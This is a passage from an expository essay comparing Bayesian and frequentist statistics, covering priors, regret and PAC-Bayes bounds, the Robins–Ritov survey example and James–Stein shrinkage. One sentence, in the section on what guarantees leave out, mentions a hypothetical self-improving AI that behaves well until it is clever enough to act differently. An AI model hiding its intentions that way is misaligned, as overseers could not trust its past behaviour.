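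They also recommend that researchers register their priors before collecting data. A researcher who has already seen the data can pick a very wide prior to favour the null hypothesis, or one concentrated on the observed effect to favour the alternative. Registration prevents this abuse, but the registered prior is still an opinion.

### Priors that express no opinion

Harold Jeffreys wanted priors that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The obvious candidate is a flat prior, but Fisher had pointed out that a prior that is flat for one version of a parameter is not flat for another. One of his examples of how distributions change was the time runners take over 100 yards. Suppose we know only that a runner takes between 10 and 20 seconds. If the prior is flat over times, the probability of finishing in under 15 seconds is 50%. Those times correspond to speeds between 5 and 10 yards per second,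 and if the prior is flat over speeds instead, the probability is 67%.

Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* discusses a similar puzzle about drawing a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. If all distances from the centre to the chord are equally probable, the chord is longer than √3 times the radius with probability one half. If the endpoints are chosen at random on the circle, the probability is one third. Neyman considered both answers correct, because "random" doesn't specify the problem until someone says how the chord is drawn. A frequentist can settle the matter by looking at the procedure, but a Bayesian with a flat prior for a physical constant has no such procedure.

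Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data, on average, distinguish a parameter value from its neighbours. For a coin whose chance of heads is p, the information per flip is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). On the log-odds scale the information is p(1 − p), so the rule gives a prior proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Converting the prior on p to the log-odds scale gives the same result.

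This removes the dependence on scale but adds a dependence on the experiment. For the coin that landed heads nine times and tails three times, there are four possible answers, depending on the prior and the stopping plan.

| Prior | Posterior mean of p |
|---|---|
| Flat in p | 0.714 |
| Jeffreys, if the plan was twelve flips | 0.731 |
| Flat in log-odds | 0.750 |
| Jeffreys, if the plan was to stop at the third tail | 0.760 |

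The plan affects the Jeffreys prior because it changes how much information we expect the experiment to give at each value of p. It is hard to see why someone's ignorance about a coin should depend on when they intend to stop flipping it. The rule makes more sense as a convention for letting the data dominate.

José Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979 with that explicit aim. They maximise the information that the data are expected to add to the prior, in the limit of many repetitions of the experiment. With one parameter, the result is usually the Jeffreys prior. With several, the analyst has to rank the parameters by importance, and different rankings can give different priors.

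Conventional priors work best for estimation. Berger notes that Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman all supported the same 95% interval for a normal mean and disagreed only about its meaning. But they report very different numbers for tests of an exact value. With ten observations whose average is 2.3 standard errors from zero, Fisher would report a p-value of 0.021, while Jeffreys would report a 28% probability that the true mean is zero. Jeffreys gives the two hypotheses equal probabilities and uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, for non-zero means. Someone has to choose the scale of this distribution, though the choice need not reflect anyone's opinion. Berger's example uses one standard deviation of the data, while the default for the t-tests in the six-expert study was about 0.71 standard deviations.

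A flat prior can also give conclusions that few people would accept. If the four readings had averaged 1 milligram, one standard error from zero, a flat prior would give odds of about 5 to 1 that θ is positive. Yet an average at least that far from zero occurs about a third of the time when the stamp is exact. Gelman has objected to such odds in epidemiology, where true effects are usually small. He also blames flat priors for published claims that the sex ratio of children varies with their parents' beauty, though a large literature shows that sex ratios hardly vary. In these cases, an informative prior is better supported than a flat one.

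### The charge that priors are invented data

In 2019 the psychologist Miguel Ángel García-Pérez argued that using an informative prior is formally equivalent to falsifying data. For a coin with probability of success p, he considered priors proportional to p^(v−1) (1 − p)^(w−1). The posterior mode under such a prior is the success rate a frequentist would get after adding v − 1 invented successes and w − 1 invented failures to the real data. He concluded that only flat priors meet the standards of research integrity.

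García-Pérez's examples show how much such a prior can matter. With v = w = 500, even twelve tails in twelve tosses leave the estimated chance of heads at 0.494. In London in 1633, 51.6% of births were boys (5,158 boys and 4,839 girls). Adding 799 imaginary births of each sex changes this only to 51.4%. Adding far fewer imaginary births, 199 boys and 9 girls, raises the original 51.6% to 52.5%. He also points out that a prior narrows the interval even when it agrees with the data. If 14 of 18 real trials succeed, a prior worth ten imaginary trials with the same success rate makes the interval nearly a fifth narrower.

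The arithmetic is correct, but falsification also requires deception. A researcher who invents ten patients deceives readers by claiming that the patients exist. A researcher who states a prior tells readers how much of the result came from outside the data, and they can repeat the analysis without it. The accusation would be fair against someone who hid the prior or described the narrower interval as the result of the experiment alone.

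The objection that a prior adds imaginary data also applies to a flat prior. If the analyst reports the posterior mean, (k + 1)/(n + 2), a flat prior for p adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. García-Pérez counts zero imaginary observations because he uses the posterior mode and describes the coin by p instead of its log-odds. Ridge regression would also be open to this objection, because it is equivalent to adding imaginary measurements of zero.

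Sometimes the added observations are real. If the ten extra trials came from an earlier experiment of the same kind, the prior pools two data sets, and Matloff would accept it. If they represent an expert's judgement, the researcher has to explain why that judgement deserves as much weight as ten trials.

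## Guarantees that do not depend on a prior being true

Some frequentist methods start from a list of weights that looks exactly like a prior. The analyst does not have to believe in the weights, because the method's guarantee holds whatever they are. Badly chosen weights only weaken the guarantee.

### Betting on the advice of a billion people

Steinhardt's main example in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* is a gambler who bets on horse races after hearing other people's advice. The gambler doesn't know which advisers are any good, or whether the races follow any pattern. Exponential weights, a method that *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) traces to Vovk in 1990, works like this:

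1. Give each adviser a starting weight, so that the weights add up to one.
2. Before each race, divide the stake among the advisers' recommended bets in proportion to their weights.
3. After the race, give each adviser a loss between 0 (the best possible result) and 1 (the worst).
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by exp(−h × loss), where h is a positive number called the learning rate.
5. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to one again, and go on to the next race.

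Suppose three advisers have equal weights, h is ½, and the losses in the first race are 0, 0.4 and 1. The gambler loses the average, 0.47. The weights then become 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25.

The gambler's regret against an adviser is the gambler's total loss minus that adviser's. If the adviser had starting weight w, the regret after T races is at most

ln(1/w)/h + hT/8.

We can prove the bound by tracking the total of all the weights, leaving out step 5 because it doesn't change their proportions. After T races, this adviser's weight is w × exp(−h × the adviser's total loss), so the total is at least that large. Each race multiplies the total by the weighted average of exp(−h × loss). By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, this average is at most exp(−h × the gambler's loss + h²/8). Multiplying over all the races gives an upper limit on the total. The lower limit cannot exceed this upper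 limit, so taking logarithms and dividing by h gives the bound. The proof requires no assumptions about how the races turn out or whether the advisers copy one another.

With a billion advisers, equal weights and 10,000 races, ln(1/w) is 20.7, the best h is 0.129, and the bound is 322. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the general formula for K advisers and T races, √((T/2) ln K). The gambler therefore loses at most about 0.03 more per race, on average, than the best adviser. A gambler who doesn't know the number of races in advance can lower h as the races go by. The bound is then 455, by a formula that Chernov (2010) proved in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*.

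The starting weights have little effect on the bound. With the same h, the bound is 197 against an adviser with a starting weight of one in a hundred, and 376 against one with a starting weight of one in a trillion. A gambler who gave the best adviser a thousandth of an equal share would add only 54 to the bound over 10,000 races. The guarantee disappears only for an adviser with a starting weight of zero.

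Steinhardt extends the idea to an infinite set of competitors, every possible computer program. Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same positive weight, so someone has to decide which ones start with more. That decision looks very much like a prior, but the bound holds for every program, including those the gambler thought unpromising.

### The same weights read as a prior

Suppose the advisers now give probabilities, and each adviser's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that adviser gave to the actual outcome. If h = 1, then exp(−loss) is that probability, so step 4 multiplies each adviser's weight by it and step 5 divides by the total. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) points out that this is Bayes' rule.

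For example, suppose adviser A has a weight of 0.8 and gave the winning horse a probability of 0.2, while adviser B has a weight of 0.2 and gave it 0.5. The new weights are 0.62 and 0.38. A Bayesian reads these as the probabilities that each adviser's model is correct, but a gambler can use them to mix the advisers' next forecasts even while thinking that both models are wrong.

This loss has no upper limit, so the earlier bound doesn't apply, but a better one does. The mixed forecast's total loss is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is at least w times the probability that any one adviser with weight w gave to the whole sequence of results, so the regret relative to that adviser is at most ln(1/w), however many rounds there are. For a billion advisers with equal weights, that is 20.7. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*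 (2023) describes this as arguably the simplest result in online learning.

Steinhardt uses such results to compare what each school assumes and guarantees. On his account, Bayesians assume that the data came from the prior and guarantee doing at least as well as any other method. A regret bound guarantees less, but it holds even if no prior describes the data. With this loss, Bayes' rule has both guarantees, and a sceptic can accept the regret bound without accepting the Bayesian guarantee.

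The second promise also covers hyperparameters. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) runs one forecaster for each value of a hyperparameter, doubling the value each time, and mixes them by Bayes' rule. Covering a millionfold range takes 21 values. With the paper's unequal starting weights, the mixture's total loss is at most 6.1 more than that of the best of the 21, so an analyst who has no idea which value is right incurs only a small extra loss with a known limit. Equal weights would reduce that limit to 3.0.

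Penalties have a similar role in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025), which starts from a density proportional to exp(−penalty) and derives a bound on regret against any competitor that increases with that competitor's penalty. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, Grillo and Zappalà (2026) use a series of rankings to learn what a decision-maker values. One of their methods uses the full posterior and the other uses the posterior mode. They prove regret bounds that hold for any sequence of answers, even inconsistent ones, though the bound for the mode needs a condition on the data. They use these bounds to guide their choice of hyperparameters for the prior, so the prior need not describe anyone's beliefs about the decision-maker.

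For other losses, exponential weights is the same as the generalised updating of Bissiri and colleagues, with h as the weight on the loss. Their framework has no automatic value for h, but the regret bound gives one, which is 0.129 for the gambler. That value depends on the number of races and advisers, so it is hard to interpret as a fact about the horses.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A regret bound is about the rounds already played. Someone who has trained a spam filter wants to know how it will do on new messages. PAC-Bayes bounds answer this kind of question (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The analyst fixes a prior P over possible filters, then uses n independent examples to choose a new distribution Q over them, by Bayes' rule or in any other way. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and c is a positive number fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ every choice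 of Q satisfies

average loss on new data ≤ average loss on the examples + c/(8n) + [KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ)]/c.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) gives a version of the bound for problems in which the analyst sees only the results of the actions taken. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. If all of Q's weight is on one filter with prior weight w, the divergence equals ln(1/w), and the bound has almost the same form as the gambler's.

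Suppose a prior gives equal weight to a billion possible filters, and one is chosen using 10,000 example messages. With probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05), the chosen filter's error rate on new messages is at most 3.4 percentage points above its rate on the examples. If the prior had given that filter a weight of one in a trillion, the limit would be 3.9 points.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) states that "every valid prior yields a valid bound". A sceptic of subjective priors needs to check only that the analyst fixed the prior P without using the examples.

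A poor prior can still make the bound useless. Suppose a neural network has a million weights with a normal prior on each, and training moves the centre of each distribution by a tenth of its standard deviation. The divergence is then 5,000, and with 10,000 examples the bound adds 50 percentage points to the error rate, even for the best c. To keep the divergence small, the prior has to be centred near the point where training will end up. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls a prior chosen without data "a wild guess" at that point.

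Researchers therefore often use part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound. If 5,000 of the examples bring the prior's centre to within a hundredth of a standard deviation for each weight, the divergence falls to 50. The other 5,000 then give a bound that adds about 7 points. The prior here is a device for getting a tight bound, and nobody has to defend it as a belief.

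### A survey in which a natural prior fails

Bayesians can use all of these guarantees too. But in 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in which a frequentist guarantee conflicts with a natural prior. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) describes a version with 100,000 characteristics recorded for each of 1,000 people, so that no two people are alike. A surveyor wants to know what share of the population has another trait that is expensive to measure. For each person, the surveyor decides at random whether to measure it, with a known probability that depends on the person's characteristics.

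The usual frequentist answer is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It divides each measured outcome (1 or 0) by that person's probability of being measured, adds up the results and divides the sum by the number of people, measured or not. A measured person who had a one-in-four chance of being measured counts as four people.

The table adapts two populations from *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012). Each survey covers 1,600 people. Half have a 75% chance of being measured and half have a 25% chance. In population 1, everyone has a 62.5% chance of having the trait. In population 2, each person's chance of having the trait equals their chance of being measured. The counts are expected values.

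| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With the trait, of 600 measured at ¾ | 375 | 450 |
| With the trait, of 200 measured at ¼ | 125 | 50 |
| Plain average of those measured | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Horvitz–Thompson estimate | 62.5% | 50% |
| True share | 62.5% | 50% |

An analyst who ignores the sampling probabilities sees 800 measured people in both cases, 500 of them with the trait. When everyone is unique, nothing else in the data distinguishes the two populations. Ritov and colleagues use this to prove that no estimator that ignores those probabilities can be reliable in both. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which uses them, is accurate however the trait is distributed. An interval of 13.6 points either side of its estimate is guaranteed at least 95% coverage by a formula from Robins and Wasserman.

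A Bayesian can easily end up ignoring the sampling probabilities. Because they are known, they enter the likelihood as constants that cancel in Bayes' rule, so they can affect the posterior only through the prior. In an example from Ritov and colleagues, a university sets the sampling probabilities for a survey of students' scholastic interests, while a statistician wants to know how many students are firstborn. Learning the probabilities gives the statistician no reason to change any belief about who is firstborn. If the prior treats everyone's chance of having the trait as a draw from one common distribution, the estimate is about 62.5%, give or take 3.4 points, in both populations.

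*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) argues that a prior of this kind is much less neutral than it looks. Suppose there are a million types of people, half with one sampling probability and half with the other, and the prior draws each type's rate independently from the common distribution. Chance differences average out over so many types, so the prior puts at least 95% probability on the average rates of the two halves being within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In population 2 they differ by 50 points. The analyst assumed independence because no connection was known, and that assumption made them almost certain that there was no selection bias.

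Bayesians can reply that their estimate goes wrong only in populations that are extremely improbable under the prior. Ritov and colleagues prove in general that if some estimator is uniformly reliable, then so is the Bayesian one, except on a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. This is a good defence for someone who really holds the prior with such confidence, but a weak one for someone who chose independence for convenience.

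The frequentist's advantage depends on knowing the sampling probabilities. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) notes that randomised trials provide this knowledge because the experimenter sets each person's chance of treatment. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) reports that Robins and Ritov showed that no estimator, Bayesian or frequentist, is uniformly reliable when the probabilities are unknown.

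### Bayesian repairs

The most direct fix is a prior that lets the chance of having the trait depend on the chance of being measured. In population 2, a Bayesian who estimates the two halves separately gets 75% and 25%, which average to the correct 50%. Separate estimation is harder when every person has a different sampling probability. *Semiparametric Bayesian causal inference* (2018) develops such priors for estimating the effects of treatments, where a patient's outcome under treatment is measured only if the patient receives it. *Double Robust Bayesian Inference on Average Treatment Effects* (2022) finds that these priors can leave some bias, and adds a correction. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) applies another correction to neural networks that imitate Bayesian inference. Under certain conditions, the corrected posterior agrees with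 a frequentist weighted estimator in large samples.

The economist Christopher Sims suggested replacing each person's data with the outcome divided by the sampling probability, or with zero if the outcome wasn't measured, and fitting a Bayesian model to those numbers. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works, but they call it "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would bother when the frequentist estimator is available. Sims also pointed out that a prior could assume that similar people have similar chances of having the trait. Robins and Wasserman answer that with so many characteristics, this assumption would have to be so strong that it would introduce a large bias.

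Dan Simpson, who had argued that a penalty is not a prior, defends the Bayesian side in *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022). He uses a prior that ignores the sampling probabilities and brings them in later, when he predicts new samples from the posterior. The result is close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In his view, a Bayesian always needs outside information to connect a model's parameters to a real population, and the sampling scheme is such information. But the two estimators are close only if the prior is wide, because his formula shrinks each group's average before weighting it. If the prior variance equals the noise variance and each group has a single observation, the formula halves every outcome.

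The most recent repair does without the ordinary likelihood. Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, add inverse-probability weights to generalised updating. They apply the method to biased registry data to study how well PSA, a blood test, predicts death from prostate cancer. They describe such problems as previously intractable within a principled Bayesian approach.

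### Priors built for one question

Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, accepts that good Bayesian procedures exist for the survey and for six other examples, but denies that their priors express anyone's beliefs. In the survey, he grants that an honest Bayesian might suspect a weak connection between the trait and the sampling probabilities. To match the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, however, a Bayesian procedure needs a prior that assumes a much stronger connection.

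The choice of prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Ritov and colleagues had earlier constructed a prior that reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the overall share. With that prior, the estimated share among people with high sampling probabilities can stay wrong however much data there is. An analyst who wanted both estimates would need a different prior for each, even though the population is the same.

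A simple example shows the source of the difficulty. Suppose there are 10,000 unknown quantities, each known to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and a laboratory measures each once with a noise variance of 1. The first 5,000 are all 0.1 and the rest are all −0.1, but the laboratory doesn't know this. A natural prior treats the quantities as independent and uniform over their range. Using it shrinks each measurement almost to zero, which is sensible because a single measurement is very noisy.

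The true average difference between the two halves is 0.2. Subtracting the raw averages gives about 0.2, with a margin of 0.04. Under squared error, the Bayesian estimate of a difference is always the difference of the Bayesian estimates, which here is about 0.0007, with a margin of 0.002. Estimating the prior's common mean and variance from the data raises this only to about 0.002. A flat prior gets the difference right, but it estimates each quantity by its raw measurement, which has at least a hundred times the squared error of guessing zero.

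A frequentist can estimate each of the 10,000 quantities as zero and still use the raw averages to estimate the difference between the two halves. These estimates contradict each other, since 10,000 zeros imply no difference between the halves, and a Bayesian may reasonably object. The frequentist accepts the contradiction because each estimate has its own error guarantee.

A Bayesian could also reply that anyone who asks about the two halves must suspect that they differ, and should have a prior that allows for a difference. This reply is convincing if the halves come from two hospitals. But 10,000 quantities can be divided in countless ways, and a prior that expresses beliefs about the quantities should not change when somebody thinks of a new question.

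Ritov concludes that such methods are in a way "frequentist procedures using Bayesian technique". This reverses the charge that frequentists use priors without naming them. He applies the same reasoning to the priors that the complete class theorem supplies. His argument targets subjective Bayesians who work with very many unknowns. It does not count against someone who treats the prior as a device for producing estimators, or who takes it from a known random mechanism.

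### What the guarantees leave out

The gambler's bound is relative to the best adviser. If that adviser loses 0.6 a race, the gambler may lose 0.63, even if never betting would have counted as a loss of only 0.5. The gambler can fix this by adding an adviser who always says not to bet, but has to think of doing so first. Choosing the advisers therefore takes some judgement about the world, just as choosing a prior does.

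The bound also assumes a limit on the loss in any one round. Yudkowsky asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle a self-improving AI that maximises smiles, and that had always done so by making people happy until it became clever enough to behave differently. Exponential weights would still have a regret bound, but the formula in *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) implies that the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If the largest possible loss in one round is a million times the gambler's loss in his worst race, the bound of 322 becomes 322 million.

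Guarantees that cover every case are often loose in a particular one. With a billion advisers and ten races, the gambler's bound is more than 10, so it guarantees nothing. In the survey, the guaranteed margin is 13.6 points, while the usual large-sample approximation gives 5.5 points for population 1 and 4.2 for population 2.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator can also give absurd answers. *Comment* (2008), part of a debate about such estimators, considers a study of 1,000 people in which one person with the trait had less than a 1 in 17,000 chance of being measured. If that person is measured, the estimated share of the population with the trait is more than 1,700%. The estimator is still unbiased because such samples are rare. *Stable Probability Weighting* (2023) retells a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus statistician who estimates the total weight of the elephants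 from one chosen at random. If that elephant weighs 4 tonnes and had a 99% chance of selection, the estimate for the whole herd is 4.04 tonnes.

These examples lead to the general Bayesian criticism that frequentist guarantees average over data sets that did not occur. Suppose the laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a good balance, whose average reading has a standard deviation of 1 milligram, and an old one, with a standard deviation of 10. An interval of 16.5 milligrams either side of the average reading has 95% coverage overall, but almost 100% with the good balance and 90% with the old one, so the 95% figure is of no interest to a laboratory that knows which balance it used.

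This criticism applies to PAC-Bayes bounds and confidence intervals but not to regret bounds, which hold for every sequence of results, including the one that occurred. Frequentists can partly answer it by calculating coverage separately for each balance. Bayesians go further and use the data only through the likelihood of what was actually observed, a rule known as the likelihood principle. In the survey, that rule removes the sampling probabilities from the analysis unless the prior depends on them. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* reports that Robins and Wasserman concluded from this in 2000 that, in such problems, any procedure with good frequentist properties must violate the likelihood principle.

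Ritov replies that Bayesians, who refuse to consider data that did not occur, themselves average over parameter values that are not true. In the survey, at least, the frequentist's average is easier to defend, because the surveyor set the chance of drawing each possible sample, whereas the chances of the other possible populations come only from the prior.

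## When a prior improves an estimate

The laboratory's four readings averaged 3 milligrams, and combining them with its prior gave an estimate of 2.4. Whether anyone believed the prior doesn't affect which number is closer to the true excess. In *Toward a Reconciliation of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Point Estimation*, Samaniego and Reneau (1994) compared the frequentist's best standard estimate with the Bayesian's posterior mean. They judged the better estimate to be the one with the lower average squared error under a true distribution of the parameter, which neither statistician knows.

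### How far off the guess can be

In the simplest case, the parameter has one true value, θ. Let y be the frequentist's unbiased estimate, with variance s². The Bayesian reports ay + (1 − a)g, where g is a prior guess and a is the weight on the data, at least 0 and less than 1. The Bayesian's estimate has variance a²s² and bias (1 − a)(g − θ), so its risk is

a²s² + (1 − a)²(g − θ)².

The frequentist's risk is s². The Bayesian's is lower if (1 − a)²(g − θ)² is less than (1 − a²)s². Since 1 − a² = (1 − a)(1 + a), dividing both sides by (1 − a)²s² gives

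(g − θ)² / s² < (1 + a) / (1 − a).

For the laboratory, a is 0.8 and the right side is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so its guess can be up to three standard errors, or 3 milligrams, from the truth.

| Weight on the data | Largest error in the guess (standard errors) | Bayesian's risk if the guess is exact (frequentist's = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
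| 0.99 | 14.1 | 0.98 |

A prior guess within one standard error of the truth improves the estimate at any weight, even if the Bayesian ignores the data. A worse guess can still improve it if the Bayesian gives the guess little enough weight. Neath and Langenfeld (2012) conclude in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches* that the Bayesian does worse than the frequentist only by being both "misguided" (making a poor guess) and "stubborn" (giving it too much weight).

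A cautious Bayesian, who gives the prior guess little weight, also gains little from it. If the guess is d standard errors from the true value, the best weight on the data is d²/(1 + d²), and the Bayesian's risk is then the same fraction of the frequentist's. For a guess three standard errors off, the best weight is 0.9 and the risk is 10% lower than the frequentist's. For a guess ten standard errors off, it is 1% lower. Choosing the best weight also requires knowing d.

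Even a correct prior does not improve the estimate for every object. If the prior variance is t², the condition for improvement becomes (g − θ)² < s² + 2t². Suppose the errors of many metal weights follow the laboratory's prior, which has variance 4. About 87% of the errors are then within 3 milligrams of zero. For the other 13% of the weights, the plain average has lower risk, but the Bayesian estimate still has lower risk on average over all the weights.

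The laboratory cannot tell which group its object belongs to. The average reading is three standard errors from the guess, and the 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 4.96 extends well beyond the threshold on both sides. Samaniego and Reneau concluded that which method is better depends crucially on the quality of the prior information. In *Fatherly Advice* (2010), a chapter of a later book on the same comparison, Samaniego describes his growing appreciation for Bayesian methods and his lasting scepticism about using them everywhere.

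### Ninety-nine priors for one novel

Samaniego compared Bayesian and frequentist estimates in an experiment with his students, which Neath and Langenfeld describe. Each of the 99 students guessed what proportion of the 758 pages in an edition of Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage* begin with a word of six or more letters. They also chose how much weight to give the data, which would be a random sample of ten pages. The frequentist would report the sample proportion. The true proportion was 30.1%, and the standard error of the sample proportion was 14.5 percentage points.

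The Bayesian estimate had lower risk than the frequentist estimate for 88 of the 99 students. Sixty-six of them had guessed within one standard error of the truth, so their guesses alone would have had lower risk than the frequentist estimate. One student guessed 73% but put a weight of 0.8 on the sample, and the resulting Bayesian estimate still had lower risk.

The number of wins doesn't show how small some of them were. The guess of 73% was 2.96 standard errors off, just under the limit of 3, and the student's risk was only 1% below the frequentist's. With a weight of 0.8 and ten pages, the guess counts as much as 2.5 imaginary pages. With the same prior and a sample of 100 pages, the student's risk would have been higher than the frequentist's, though by less than half a percent.

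The small sample also helped the students. With 100 pages, the standard error would have been 4.6 points, and far fewer guesses would have won on their own. All 99 contests were also about the same true value, and anyone who reads English has some idea of what it is. Many people's priors were good enough for this question, but a class could do much worse on a less familiar one.

### Intervals

Neath and Langenfeld extended the contest to 95% intervals. The frequentist uses the usual confidence interval, y ± 1.96s, and the Bayesian uses a narrower credible interval with a half-width of 1.96s√a.

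Neath and Langenfeld judged the intervals by a loss function that penalised the distance by which an interval missed the truth, plus 0.025 times its length. Under this loss, each side's standard 95% interval is its best one. They had first considered a fixed penalty for any miss, but a Bayesian's best interval under that loss is wider than the usual 95% credible interval, so the comparison would not have used the best Bayesian method.

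The threshold no longer has a simple formula, but it behaves much as before. With a weight of 0.8 on the data, the credible interval has the lower risk if the guess is within about 3.1 standard errors of the truth. At that distance, the interval's coverage is about 92%. In the word-length experiment, 90 of the 99 students beat the frequentist.

This loss function penalises near misses only lightly. Length accounts for about five-sixths of the frequentist's risk, so a shorter interval can win even if it misses more often. Fourteen of the 90 winning intervals had coverage below 95%, so a frequentist who has promised 95% coverage would not call them improvements. The lowest coverage was 69%, for a student who guessed 11% and put a weight of 0.3 on the data.

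### Ten estimates at once

The laboratory cannot tell from one object whether its guess is close enough, but with ten it can estimate how far the true values are from the guess as a group. The squares of the ten estimates add up to 20, and each estimate has a noise variance of 1. Noise adds 1 to each square on average, so the squares of the true values probably add up to about 10. The raw estimates are too spread out, and shrinking them should help.

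Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that with three or more means some other estimator always has a lower total risk than the raw estimates. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for one in 1961. For k estimates whose squares add up to S, it multiplies each estimate by

1 − (k − 2)/S.

For the ten objects this is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so an estimate of 3 becomes 1.8.

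To see why it works, replace k − 2 with any positive number b. James and Stein expand the total squared error and show that its average is

k − b × [2(k − 2) − b] × (average of 1/S).

The raw estimates have a total risk of k. Since 1/S is always positive, shrinking lowers the total risk whenever b is between 0 and 2(k − 2), whatever the true values are, and lowers it most at b = k − 2. With two means the range for b is empty, and James and Stein confirm that the raw estimates are admissible for one or two means.

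The table compares three rules for ten objects. The fixed rule multiplies every estimate by four-fifths, as the laboratory's original prior does. The James–Stein figures are upper limits calculated from a formula in Efron and Morris (1975), *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*.

| Sum of squared true values | Raw estimates | Fixed four-fifths | James–Stein, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
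| 0 | 10 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 46.4 | 9.9 |

The fixed rule does well when the sum is near 40, the value expected under its prior for ten objects, and very badly when the sum is 1,000. The James–Stein rule shrinks less as the estimates spread out, so its expected total error is never higher than that of the raw estimates.

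### The same factor from a normal prior

A Bayesian can reach the formula by another route, which Efron and Morris set out. With a normal prior of mean 0 and known variance t², the posterior mean multiplies each estimate by

1 − 1/(1 + t²).

When t² is unknown, an empirical Bayesian can estimate 1/(1 + t²) by (k − 2)/S, because under this prior the average value of (k − 2)/S is 1/(1 + t²). This gives the James–Stein factor. For the ten objects, (k − 2)/S is 8/20, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1.5. Maximising the marginal likelihood gives a prior variance of 1.

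Having to estimate t² increases the risk only a little. If the true values have a variance t² of 1, the average risk per object is 1 for the raw estimates, 0.5 for a Bayesian who knows t² and 0.6 for James–Stein, which estimates it from the data.

If S is less than 8, the factor in the formula is negative and every estimate changes sign. Setting the factor to zero in such cases lowers the total risk at every set of true values, so the James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. In 1971 William Strawderman found proper priors whose posterior means are admissible and have lower total risk than the raw estimates at every set of true values, provided at least five means are being estimated. A Bayesian who uses one of these priors therefore has the same guarantee that James and Stein proved without a prior.

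### Eighteen baseball players

Few people used the estimator at first. Efron and Morris report that the statistician John Tukey said in 1972 that it would save no more than ten per cent in practice. They tested it on batting averages, the proportion of a player's official turns at bat that produce a hit. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and predicted their averages for the rest of it. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente because they knew he was an exceptional hitter, which made him a hard case for the method.

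Efron and Morris converted the averages to a scale on which the noise variance is about 1, and shrank them towards their overall mean instead of zero. Estimating that mean from the data changes k − 2 to k − 3 in the formula. The resulting factor was 0.209, so each player's estimate kept about a fifth of its distance from the mean, because most of the differences between players after 45 turns at bat were luck.

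| Player | First 45 turns | James–Stein | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| E. Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.226 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

On the converted scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for James–Stein, which was closer for 15 of the 18 players. James–Stein reduced the error by about 70%, far more than Tukey's 10%. But the method should do best when abilities are similar, and professional players in the same leagues have fairly similar abilities.

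Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinking made the prediction worse. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, uses the term "Clemente problem" for cases like this, where a low total error hides a poor estimate for an unusual case. In theory the error can grow much more than it did for Clemente. When k means are estimated together, the risk for a single mean can rise to roughly k/4 times the risk of its raw estimate.

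Efron and Morris's remedy limits how far any estimate can move. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, the highest possible risk for one player falls from 4.60 to 1.52, and the method keeps 80% of the theoretical saving. Clemente's prediction becomes 0.351, close to his actual 0.346. But the limit also restricts Thurman Munson's estimate, which was already the worst of the 18, and the total error rises to about 5.8.

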